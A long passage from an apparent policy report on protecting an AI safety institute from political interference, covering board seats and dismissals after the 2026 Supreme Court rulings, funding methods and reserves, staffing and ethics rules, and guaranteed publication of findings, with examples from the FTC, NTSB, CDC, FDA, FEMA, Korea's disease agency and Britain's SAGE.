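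A new government often has allies on a board from the start, especially if the board reserves seats for both main parties. When Trump took office in January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair resigned within weeks, as is customary, so the president's party needed only one appointment to gain a majority. Had it started with no allies on the five-seat board, it would not have been expected to gain a majority until the third year. Reserving seats for parties also encourages members to see themselves as party representatives, so an institute's charter should specify expertise, not party affiliation.

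### Resignations, empty seats and acting heads

A hostile leadership can open seats ahead of schedule by pushing members out with threats, public attacks or an unbearable workload. Members who resign in protest also give it a seat to fill. The damage is smaller if a successor serves only the rest of the departing member's term. DeLeeuw's term on the NTSB, for example, was due to end on 31 December 2026, the same date Brown's would have ended.

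Empty seats can help a country's leadership as much as friendly appointments. Suppose it has two allies on a board of five. If two of the other three members leave, the allies can win every vote 2–1 without parliament having to approve anyone new. Dismissals had a similar effect at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work. In 2025, Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners before their staggered five-year terms ended, which no president had done before. As of July 2026, the commission had two Republicans, one Democrat and two empty seats without nominees, according to *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The board that supervises American credit unions has only one of its three members left after two dismissals, which are described in KBRA's *New Supreme Court ruling creates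 streamlined path for President Trump*.

Belonging to the president's party does not guarantee protection from dismissal either. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the administration dismissed a second NTSB member, the Republican Todd Inman, who called his removal a "political hit job". The five-seat board then listed three members, and DeLeeuw was due to join them.

A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision, stops two or three remaining members from acting as the full board. But leaders who want to silence an AI safety institute can exploit this rule by leaving seats empty until the board cannot act. The charter should therefore require a quorum to dismiss the director or withhold a report, and let staff publish routine findings without a board vote.

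The choice of chair matters too, since the chair often controls the agenda and the staff. Trump named a new FTC chair on his first day in office. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, the commissioners elected their own chair, and an institute's board could do the same. Replacing the chair does not by itself shift the board's majority, because the former chair may stay on as a member. Jerome Powell remained a governor of the Federal Reserve Board after Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair in 2026.

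When an agency has a single director instead of several commissioners, a minister who can name an acting head controls it on the day the post falls vacant, without waiting to appoint a majority. Acting heads who want to keep the job, or return safely to another one, have good reason to do what the minister wants. The charter needs to set a deadline for filling the post and make a career scientist the acting head in the meantime. It also needs to protect the acting head from dismissal, so that the minister can't keep replacing them until someone complies. If the deadline passes, the power to appoint could move to the board.

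### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

American drafters can no longer rely on the usual legal protection for board members. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to end for-cause protection for FTC commissioners, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The law had let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

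Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them. Roberts cited the First Congress, which in 1789 treated removal as part of the president's power. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, all of which the Court considers executive.

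Roberts's argument from accountability would apply in any democracy. When one elected person is in charge, voters know whom to credit, blame or remove. He added that insulating an agency from the president does not insulate it from politics, because Congress gains the influence that the president loses. On this point he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent.

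Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, answered that the Constitution does not say who may remove officials and leaves that question to Congress and the president. For about 140 years they had settled it by creating expert commissions whose members were protected from dismissal. She argued that some decisions should depend on expertise and the public good rather than on who has the favour of those in power. She also quoted the Court's 1935 observation that someone who serves at another's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence".

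Roberts's argument is strongest for an agency that fines companies and writes rules, because voters should be able to reverse those decisions. It is much weaker for an agency that only tests models, because voters cannot judge how a president handled a dangerous model if the president can dismiss the testers before they report.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that Congress will struggle to take back powers it gave to agencies it believed to be independent, because a president can veto the attempt. Anyone designing an American AI agency with power over companies should therefore assume that the president will control that power and that Congress may need two-thirds majorities to withdraw it.

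A week after the ruling, Jocelyn Samuels, one of the dismissed discrimination commissioners, dropped her lawsuit, saying that the ruling left her no viable path. The FTC has two members left, both from the president's party, according to the National Law Review. In October the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case of a dismissed labour board member who claimed the kind of protection that judges have (Naham, 2026, *SCOTUS rejects Trump-fired board member claiming judge-like 'protections' for 'unpopular' moves*). The refusal sets no precedent, but it left her dismissal in place.

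### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve Board while she challenged her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the Court upheld the governors' for-cause protection and found that Trump had not given Cook the notice and hearing the law requires. The Court left the lower courts to decide whether he had sufficient cause.

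The majority based the exception on history. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, also had some independence from the president. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. An AI safety institute could hardly use the exception, because no similar body existed in the founding era.

The *Cook* ruling is more useful as a guide to procedure. Roberts wrote that letting a president remove a governor without notice or judicial review would turn for-cause protection into "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Notice, a hearing and a court's power to keep the official in post during the case make a removal rule enforceable while the official is still in office. Without them, an official has to leave first and sue afterwards. Brown lost his NTSB seat on 5 May 2025 and waited almost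 18 months for a ruling. Even if he had won, he would have had only two months of his term left.

Countries outside the United States can adopt these protections, since *Slaughter* binds only American institutions. They should define "cause" narrowly. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court declined to define the word exactly, and a phrase such as "loss of confidence" would let a minister dismiss a leader over an unwelcome finding.

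### Whether an advisory body escapes the rule

The opinion in *Slaughter* leaves some room to argue that it does not cover most AI safety institutes, which write no rules and punish nobody. Five of the six justices in the majority joined a passage saying that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. The passage mentions work "of an investigative and informative nature" that helps Congress legislate. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not fully define executive power, but said that an agency uses it when it carries out Congress's orders against private parties.

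On 31 October 2026 a federal district judge held that the president can remove members of the National Transportation Safety Board at will because they wield executive power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. This is the closest test so far of whether an AI safety institute's leaders could be protected from dismissal, because the board does very similar work. Democracy Forward, which represented the plaintiff, describes that work as investigating accidents, writing reports and making safety recommendations.

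But an institute that tests models only with the developer's agreement has a better claim to be purely advisory than the NTSB, which can compel witnesses and documents and hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. The ruling also comes from a single trial judge and does not bind other courts. Still, lawyers writing in the National Law Review say there seems to be little room left to protect the leaders of investigative bodies from dismissal. The *Slaughter* dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies at risk, although that board investigates industrial accidents and cannot issue fines.

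The US AI testing centre in its present form would probably not qualify. It sits inside the Commerce Department, mainly informs the executive branch, makes agreements with companies on the government's behalf and represents American interests abroad. A separate body that tested models and reported to Congress would have a much stronger case.

Shira Perlmutter's dismissal supports this view. She headed the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, and advised Congress on copyright. The White House dismissed her in May 2025, a day after her office released a draft report on the use of copyrighted work to train AI models. Nobody has proved that the report was the reason. An appeals court let her stay in her job during her lawsuit, partly because she advised Congress, and the Supreme Court left that order in place without deciding who was right.

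Critics of voluntary testing want institutes to have the power to compel access to models. In the United States, a body with that power would be acting against private parties, so its leaders would probably lose whatever chance they had of protection from dismissal by the president. Drafters could avoid this by giving the power to a regulator and keeping the testing in a separate advisory body, but the testers would then depend on the regulator for access.

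### What else remains open in American law

*Slaughter* concerned officials at the top of an agency and did not settle whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who hold some authority but answer to a more senior official. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the removal of such officers when a department head appoints them. If the director of the US AI testing centre is an inferior officer, a law might still bar the commerce secretary from dismissing the director without cause. The Congressional Research Service says that *Slaughter* calls into question both whether such restrictions are valid and whether the president can dismiss inferior officers directly. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal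 employees.

Lower courts have begun to look for limits on the government's power to dismiss officials. On 1 December 2026 a federal district judge refused to throw out a lawsuit by Tania Nemer, a dismissed immigration judge who alleges discrimination over her sex, national origin and political background. The judge rejected the government's claim that it may dismiss immigration judges regardless of civil rights law or the First Amendment, according to Raw Story's *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim* (2026). Nemer has not yet won, and a victory may not help a director dismissed over a test result, because the First Amendment generally does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

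A law that requires reasons for a dismissal is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that limits which reasons are allowed, but it offers weak protection. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so. A judge later found that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again.

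Rules about how a board makes decisions are legally safer than limits on removing its members. The Congressional Research Service says the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and it lists quorums and supermajority votes among the options Congress still has. It warns that both can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. An institute should therefore require a supermajority to suppress a finding but never to release one. A president could still replace the whole board, but would have to do so openly and find enough new members willing to vote for secrecy.

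An American charter can still include for-cause protection, as long as nothing else depends on it. When the Court has struck down such clauses, it has usually left the rest of the statute standing. The charter should state that the duties to test, keep records and report continue even if a court removes the directors' protection. Fixed terms remain lawful, although a president may end one early.

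## Securing money and staff

Even a director who cannot be dismissed needs staff and computers to test a model, and political leaders can weaken the institute by withholding them. Leaders did much of this at the CDC even though Congress kept appropriating money for the agency.

### Five ways to pay for an institute

| Method | Example | Who can cut it | How fast | Risk of industry capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
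| Yearly appropriation | CDC | The legislature, or an executive that withholds the money | Within a year, or at once | Low |
| Multi-year settlement | British government departments | The finance ministry or a new government | Months | Low |
| Industry fees | FDA drug reviews | The legislature when the fee law expires, or the companies if they pay voluntarily | Up to five years, or at once | High |
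| Endowment | Nesta, a British innovation foundation | Nobody, unless the law lets ministers take it back | Slowly, through poor returns | Low, unless the fund owns AI shares |
| Central bank model | US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The legislature, or an agency head who declines the money | Months, or at once | Low |

Yearly appropriations keep an agency answerable to elected legislators, but they also give its opponents an annual chance to cut its funding. A multi-year settlement avoids the yearly budget fight and lets the agency sign longer contracts, but a new government can still cancel the settlement. In August 2024 Britain's incoming Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, saying its predecessor had never budgeted for them. It revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, the following June.

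An endowment is a fund whose investment returns pay an institution's running costs. Britain created Nesta in 1998 with £250 million from the National Lottery and made it an independent charity in 2012. An institute that spends 80 million a year and draws 4 per cent of its fund annually would need to start with 2 billion. Few governments will hand over that much, and voters would have little control over an institute that had gone wrong. The fund would also have to avoid shares in AI developers, some of which make up a large share of the stock market indices that such funds usually follow.

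Central banks pay their own costs, largely from interest on the securities they hold. An AI safety institute has no such income, but a legislature can entitle it to some of another institution's. Congress did this for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can draw what it needs from the Federal Reserve up to a cap, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, who was also the White House budget director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. That July Congress cut the cap by almost half. A charter that copies this model should make the payments automatic, so that a hostile acting head cannot refuse them.

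### What user fees did to drug regulation

Before 1992 the FDA was short of reviewers, and a new drug typically waited about two years or more for approval. Congress then let the agency charge manufacturers fees, and the agency promised in return to meet review deadlines. The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers, and waiting times fell by roughly half. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's spending on regulating human drugs.

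Drug companies gain influence over the FDA because the law that makes them pay it fees expires every five years. Before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, and both sides know that many reviewers' salaries depend on renewal. The current law runs until September 2027. For the first ten years of the fees, the agency could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. Manufacturers had less reason to want that monitoring.

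In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, it concerns haste, and a deadline set by ministers might have done the same harm. The drug evidence therefore better supports the claim that fees shape an agency's pace and priorities than the claim that companies can buy approval. An AI developer would want a similar limit on review time, such as a promise that testing will never delay a release by more than ten days.

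Fees are also weak protection against politicians. The FDA's tobacco centre gets all its money from fees on tobacco companies. Yet in *New York v. Kennedy* (2025), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit recorded the suing states' claim that the health department had put large parts of the staff on leave there and in other units that year.

The trade would be worse for an AI safety institute because so few companies would pay. If five developers shared a budget of 80 million equally, each would provide 16 million, and losing one would cut the budget by a fifth. A legislature that wants companies to pay can reduce each company's power over the institute by having the tax authority collect a levy from every large developer under a formula in the statute. The institute would then get the same budget whatever any one company paid. In the United States, leaving collection to the tax authority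 would also help keep the institute purely advisory.

### How long a reserve lasts

An institute that spends 80 million a year and holds 40 million in reserve can keep operating for six months after losing all its funding, if it has no notice periods to honor. In practice, it will have contracts that require notice. Suppose it spends 42 million a year on staff, who get three months' notice, 30 million on computing, whose supplier gets six months' notice, and 8 million on everything else.

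To pay what it owes when it closes, the institute has to hold back 10.5 million for staff, 15 million for computing and 2 million for other costs during the staff's last three months. That leaves 12.5 million, less than two months of normal spending. The director has to send redundancy notices when that money runs out.

| Commitments | Director must give staff notice | Testing stops |
|---|---|---|
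| No notice owed to anyone | Not applicable | After 6 months |
| Three months for staff, six for computing | After 1.9 months | After 4.9 months |
| Three months for staff, one for computing, with computing use halved after the first month | After 4.2 months | After 7.2 months |

A flexible computing contract therefore more than doubles the time before the first irreversible step. It will probably cost more per hour of use, and the institute should treat the extra cost as insurance. The table's estimates are still optimistic because they leave out redundancy pay and assume that testers stay until the money runs out, even though AI developers would start trying to recruit the best of them in the first week.

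A six-month reserve is enough to outlast a budget dispute such as the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, which lasted 43 days. But a hostile government can stay in office for four years, and covering that period would require 320 million. A reserve mainly gives the legislature or a court time to act.

The statute has to let the institute spend the reserve when its normal funding lapses, because American agencies generally cannot do so without authority from Congress. It should also forbid layoffs during a lapse. The Trump administration laid off staff at several agencies during the 2025 shutdown, and unions that sued have reached a settlement in principle, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

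### What Korea's agency gained in 2020

In 2020, South Korea's government nearly shrank its disease control centre while trying to strengthen it. In June it announced that the centre would become a separate agency with independent authority over personnel, budget and organisation, according to Jo's *Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Upgraded*. But the interior ministry's draft would have moved the centre's research institute to the health ministry and cut the centre's staff from 907 to 746.

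In *The 'KDCA' Remains Only Half Upgraded*, the journalist Choi suspected the two ministries of acting in their own interest, since the same plan gave the health ministry an extra vice-minister. He added that the health minister had put general administrators in important posts at the centre during the pandemic. The article was commentary and offered no direct proof of the motive. The three bodies had in fact tentatively agreed on the transfer, Choi reported in *"Full Review"... Disease Agency Promotion Tangled from the First Step*.

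President Moon Jae-in ordered a review two days after the interior ministry released the draft. Critics had called the upgrade merely nominal, and the ruling party and the government then decided to leave the research institute with the agency (Jeon, *Health Research Institute Will Not Join Ministry of Welfare*). The agency opened on 12 September 2020 with 1,476 posts, 569 more than before. Of the added posts, 384 were new and the rest were reassignments (Jo, *Strengthening staff by over 560*). Wider legal reforms raised the number of epidemiological investigators from 30 to 100 (Shin and Ki, 2026, *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*).

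The agency still cannot set its own size, which a presidential decree fixes. In 2026 the interior minister proposed adding one person to maintain new buildings, which would raise the permanent staff of the agency's affiliated bodies from 911 to 912. The proposal, the Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *질병관리청과 그 소속기관 직제 일부개정령안*, records that the budget ministry agreed. It would also add a vaccine researcher until the end of 2028, and the agency would have to fill that post with an official from the drug safety ministry.

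No hostile government has tested the Korean arrangement, so it is weak evidence that such a design protects an agency. Drafters can still learn from it that the statute should settle who decides the number of posts and who owns the research capacity. Authority to choose staff is of little use if another ministry can refuse to approve any posts. An AI safety institute whose ministry owned its computing cluster would be as dependent as a disease agency without a laboratory.

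### A full budget and empty offices at the CDC

Congress protected almost all of the CDC's budget for 2026. The Trump administration proposed $4.321 billion and Congress provided $9.148 billion, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which counts core funding slightly differently, puts the CDC's funding at $9.227 billion, 0.2 per cent less than in 2025. The final bill also rejected nearly all the major cuts across the health budget, CT Mirror (2026) reported.

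The administration has proposed $5.485 billion for the CDC for 2027. The CDC's budget table shows this as a cut of $1.228 billion, or 18 per cent, after adjusting for several programmes that the proposal moves out of the agency. Without that adjustment, the cut is 41 per cent.

The CDC lost staff even though it kept its funding. It had 12,705 civil servants in March 2025. By May 2026, 3,539 had left and another 271 were on paid leave and barred from their normal duties, according to CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*. Together they made up 30 per cent of the workforce. The estimate comes from a union-backed analysis and includes people who retired or resigned as well as those the agency laid off.

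The CDC has been slow to replace the workers it lost. It hired 95 people from January to July 2026, or about one for every six who had been laid off or put on leave, according to the union figures in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). That is one hire for every 40 of the 3,810 workers lost in total. The health department told ABC News that it was hiring strategically and that the CDC continued to meet its critical responsibilities.

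The union counts about 50 programmes that Congress funds but have few staff. The Alzheimer's programme received $41 million in 2026 and had no staff, according to Associated Press' *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026). The smoking office received $246 million, and its staff were gone too. Contractors do some of the work. The administration also ended 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent, according to Legis1's summary of a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report.

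Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, welcomed Congress's 2026 legislation because it required staffing for the programmes it restored, according to OncoDaily's *Tom Frieden*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that senators also kept a rule requiring agencies to submit a spending plan within 45 days of the budget becoming law. A spending plan shows legislators where the money should go, but it doesn't require agencies to hire scientists. A charter should set a minimum number of technical staff and let the director recruit up to that number without a minister's approval.

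### What the courts did

In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs, and within days it put that many people on leave. Secretary Kennedy acknowledged that the department had not closely examined what those employees did, because that would take too long and lose "political momentum". Nineteen states and the District of Columbia sued. On 1 July a federal judge ordered the department to stop carrying out the plan at four of its units, finding it probably arbitrary and unlawful. In September the First Circuit refused to suspend the order. The government then dropped its appeal, and in April 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Dismantling of Health and Human Services*.

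The states won at every stage, but the order covered only some parts of the CDC and did not require the department to reinstate anyone. Kennedy told a House committee that people who had received layoff notices would stay on leave until the injunction ended, CBS News reported. So the litigation kept many experts on the payroll but away from their work. An AI tester on leave for a year would return to completely different models.

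The states could sue because they relied on the CDC. They had sent samples to its laboratories and used its data on the health of mothers and infants, and the court accepted that losing these services harmed them directly. An AI safety institute would have fewer such plaintiffs, because the users of its results are mostly ministries and developers. The institute would be safer if hospitals, power companies and local governments also relied on its tests, and if the statute gave them and the institute's staff a right to sue.

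A more specific law helped the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave FEMA control of its own staffing and barred its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, from substantially reducing its functions. In late 2025 the department told FEMA to plan for a 50 per cent staff cut, despite objections from FEMA's supervisors. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled the plan unlawful and wrote that the number looked "as if pulled from thin air", according to ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026).

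FEMA's law gave the judge a clear rule to apply, but it deserves only part of the credit. The department had not carried out the full cut by the time of the ruling, and its leadership had changed. The law also did not stop other losses. More than 4,300 people, about 17 per cent of the workforce, left FEMA in the 2025 budget year, while it hired about 2,900. An AI charter could copy the rule and add computing to it: *the minister may not substantially reduce the institute's functions, technical staff or computing capacity, and the director decides staffing within the budget.*

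Leaders can also drive out an agency's staff by moving the agency. In 2019 the US agriculture department relocated two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the affected staff left rather than move. In October 2026 a judge blocked the same department from moving about 2,600 employees while a legal challenge proceeds (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*). AI testers can find other work more easily than agricultural economists, so a charter should require the legislature's approval to move the institute to another city.

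### Civil service protection and the new US category

Career civil servants in most democracies keep their jobs when the government changes. A US agency that wants to dismiss one for poor work or misconduct generally has to give 30 days' notice, hear the employee's reply and defend the decision if the employee appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

These rules protect a new institute less well than an old one. New employees usually lack full protection for their first year or two, and in February 2025 federal agencies dismissed roughly 25,000 people, most of them recent hires. The appeals board is also fragile. It lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, under presidents of both parties, and again for several months in 2025.

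The administration has also claimed that the president's constitutional powers let it dismiss career staff without following these rules. According to Wagner's *Judge* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim in October 2026, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". This is a trial court ruling, and higher courts may rule differently after *Slaughter*.

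A rule that the government's personnel office completed in February 2026 lets the president move career posts that influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Officials in these posts can lose their jobs without the usual procedure or an appeal to an outside board. The office estimated that about 50,000 posts would move, around 2 per cent of the federal workforce. Supporters argue that an elected president needs officials who will carry out the programme voters chose, and that dismissing bad officials takes too long. The rule forbids loyalty tests, but if a superior applies one anyway, the dismissed official cannot complain to an outside board.

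An engineer who runs tests should fall outside the category, but a senior evaluator who drafts recommendations on safeguards might fall within it. The statute can settle this by stating that testing models, keeping records and reporting results are not policy work. This would be consistent with the no-instruction rule, which already leaves policy decisions to the minister.

### Hiring from AI companies

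An institute competes with AI developers for staff. The US government's general pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress has made exceptions for other agencies, letting the main financial regulators set their own pay and the FDA pay some scientists up to the president's salary of $400,000.

A pay exception can become a means of control if a minister approves each salary, because the minister can then refuse a raise to a tester who has written an unwelcome report. The statute should set a pay band and let the director set salaries within it. It should also give well-paid specialists the same protection from dismissal as other staff, because governments often hire them on short contracts that a hostile leadership can decline to renew.

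People who come from AI companies may still own shares in them. US law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules normally keep them off matters involving a former employer for a year. An AI safety institute needs stricter rules:

- New staff disclose their shares in AI companies and sell them within a fixed period. Those who cannot find a buyer, as may happen with a private company, stay off that company's models until they can.
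- Nobody helps to decide a finding about a former employer's model for two years, though they may answer colleagues' technical questions in writing.
- Staff who leave wait six months, on full pay, before joining a company whose models they tested.
- A career ethics officer applies these rules and publishes a summary of who stayed out of which evaluation.

The last rule also guards against political capture, because a minister who decided conflicts of interest could use that power to take a particular tester off a particular model. However, strict rules can leave a small team short of testers. If four of the six people who test biological risks used to work for the same developer, only two can judge its models. The institute would then have to recruit from a wider range of employers or borrow testers from universities.

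### GAO's safeguards, and whether they lasted

Staff can protect a finding only if they can report interference safely. GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) examined four health agencies, using employee interviews and a confidential hotline. None of the agencies had a procedure that defined political interference or explained how to report it. None had identified any formal internal allegations from 2010 to 2021, although employees at three of them described incidents to GAO. Some employees had not reported incidents because they assumed their leaders already knew. A lack of formal complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody has interfered.

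The 11 experts whom GAO convened in 2023 said agencies should have clear processes, including an integrity policy and a written record of how they reach decisions in normal times and in emergencies. The experts also recommended training staff to use those processes and having supporting structures, such as advisory committees that make independent recommendations. They wanted agencies to say publicly when a political official stops, delays or alters a normal process. One warned that openness can slow decisions, and another that it can make officials less candid. GAO did not assess how well any of these safeguards would work.

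Most of the agencies' integrity policies did not last. The FDA adopted a policy defining political interference in December 2023, and the health department, the NIH and the CDC followed between September and October 2024. In May 2025, when the CDC's policy was seven months old, President Trump signed an order on what he called "gold standard science", which told agencies to return to the integrity policies they had on 19 January 2021. The order's principles that scientists should share their data and admit uncertainty are sound. But it also makes a political appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, so an employee who reports interference by appointees may have to report it to a political appointee.

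The health department launched an optional training course in January 2025. By March, GAO counted 131 people at the CDC who had taken it, about 1 per cent of the staff, and seven at the federal preparedness office. Two months is a short time, but an optional course will mostly attract people who already care about the subject. Advisory committees fared no better, since Kennedy dismissed the whole vaccine committee that June.

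The agencies had put nearly all these safeguards in documents that the next administration could withdraw without a vote. An AI safety institute's statute should define interference and set out the reporting procedure. Complaints should go to an auditor who answers to the legislature, as GAO does, and who can demand the raw test results and dated drafts.

Secrecy makes it harder to protect whistleblowers among AI testers than among epidemiologists. US law protects some disclosures of classified information to inspectors general and to Congress, but not to the press. The main whistleblower statute also excludes policy-making posts, so a tester whom the president reclassified into one would have to rely on the agency's own rules. A charter should protect every employee and contractor, identifying them by function, and the auditor needs staff with security clearance before the first complaint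 arrives.

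## Guaranteeing publication of findings

An institute with secure funding, protected staff and a director whom nobody can dismiss can still have no influence if its findings stay secret. For a hostile leader, suppressing a report is easier and less risky than altering it or dismissing the director. An angry tester may leak the original version of an altered finding, and a dismissed director can give interviews. To suppress a report, the leader need only delay approving it, and outsiders rarely know that it exists.

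Officials can also withhold findings without disputing them, through what looks like ordinary administration. On 21 January 2025, a day after President Trump returned to office, the acting US health secretary paused most public communication by health agencies until a political appointee had approved it. New governments often pause announcements briefly, but the CDC's weekly report missed two issues in a row, its first interruption in more than 60 years, while bird flu was spreading in American dairy herds.

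An agency may also withhold findings without being told to. In February 2022, under President Biden, the *New York Times* reported that the CDC had published little of the data it had collected for over a year on COVID-19 hospital patients' age, race and vaccination status. A spokeswoman said this was partly because the agency feared people would misinterpret the data. A no-instruction rule would not have helped, because nobody seems to have instructed the CDC to withhold it.

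### Three publication rules

| Rule | What it takes to keep a finding secret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by permission | A superior does not reply | US AI testing centre |
| Right to publish | The agency's head decides not to publish, perhaps under pressure | Canada's chief public health officer |
| Default publication | Someone invokes a listed exception | Australian Centre for Disease Control |

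Requiring an agency to get permission before it publishes lets ministers hear bad news before journalists do, and the government can prepare a response. But the reported halt to the US centre's evaluations in 2026 shows how easily a government can withdraw permission.

A right to publish removes the minister's veto but leaves each release to the agency's director. A director who wants another term or a bigger budget then has to decide whether each finding is worth a quarrel with the minister. If the law requires publication by default, release becomes routine. The director can tell an angry minister that the law leaves no choice, and anyone who wants a finding withheld has to request it and give a reason.

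Default publication also has drawbacks. It releases preliminary findings along with solid ones, and staff may put less of their advice in writing if they know outsiders will read it. If the exceptions are broad, officials can still withhold findings.

### Pressure on the CDC's weekly report

Paul Alexander, an appointee who advised the health department's chief spokesman, asked for edits to the CDC's weekly report in 2020. In an email of 8 August he complained that the CDC seemed to be writing "hit pieces on the administration". He wanted publication to stop until someone outside the agency, such as himself, had read each article.

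One article that annoyed him covered an outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia, which was awkward for an administration that wanted schools to reopen. Another, on prescriptions of a malaria drug the president had promoted, came out in September after weeks of delay.

Accounts differ on how much damage the appointees did. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, told senators that September that nobody had compromised the report's scientific integrity. *The War Over Science* (Long, 2021) describes "successful alterations" to the reports. A House subcommittee later listed 19 CDC publications that appointees had tried to change, delay or block, and found that some of these attempts had succeeded. These accounts are compatible if the appointees mostly affected timing and wording and left the data alone. Even then, a delayed article may come out after the decision it should have informed.

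The report's editor, Charlotte Kent, told the subcommittee that she was told to delete Alexander's August email and understood that the instruction came from Redfield. When she looked for the email, it was already gone. Redfield said he had only told staff to ignore it. Investigators obtained a copy anyway, but an institute should not count on investigators recovering missing emails. It should log every outside request to change or delay a finding, and an external auditor should hold a copy.

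The weekly timetable gave the report some protection because readers would have noticed a missing issue at once, but they could not have noticed a missing article. An AI safety institute therefore needs both fixed publication dates and a public list of what it is working on.

### How the FDA released its vaccine standards

In September 2020 the FDA drafted guidance on the evidence it would want before authorising a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use. Manufacturers would have to follow at least half their trial participants for two months or more after the last dose. That made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November very unlikely. The guidance needed White House clearance, and on 23 September President Trump said the plan sounded political and the White House might not approve it. The guidance stayed at the White House for about two weeks.

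The FDA published the two-month standard another way. It releases briefing papers before its vaccine advisory committee meets, and on 6 October it posted the papers for the 22 October meeting, with the standard in them. The White House also cleared the formal guidance on 6 October, and Trump complained on Twitter of a "political hit job". Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December.

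The White House had a better claim to review this document than Alexander had to edit CDC articles. By mid-November more than 1,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day, and how long to wait for safety data in such conditions is partly a question for elected leaders. They could still have overruled the FDA after the document was published on 6 October, but they would have had to do so openly.

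The FDA also had industry support that an AI safety institute may lack. It had already told manufacturers what it expected, and the biotechnology industry's trade association had urged the government to publish the guidance because companies wanted the public to trust their vaccines. An AI developer would rarely urge the release of a finding that its own model is dangerous.

A government can also block publication through public meetings by cancelling them. In early 2025 the FDA cancelled its vaccine advisory committee's March meeting on the next winter's flu vaccine. A charter that relies on public meetings should therefore fix their dates in the statute and require the institute to release its papers even if a meeting doesn't take place.

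### From secret to published minutes in Britain

When the pandemic began, the British government did not publish the names of SAGE's members or its minutes. Long traces the secrecy over names to advice from a government security body and to the normal procedure for the emergency committee that SAGE advised. The best argument for such secrecy, given by Jarman and colleagues, is that it can shield advisers from lobbying and let them tell leaders things they do not want to hear.

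The arrangement broke down in late April 2020, when the press revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief political adviser, and Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked on the Conservative election campaign, had sat in on meetings. The government published most of the members' names in early May and the first large batch of minutes at the end of the month. By then other scientists had founded a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, told Long that the secrecy had made room for the new group, but that its creation had also entrenched distrust of the official one.

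From the minutes, outsiders could see which questions ministers had asked and which they had not, such as how to shield vulnerable people or how to weigh infections against harm to education and the economy. They could also see when SAGE did not meet because nobody had asked for its advice.

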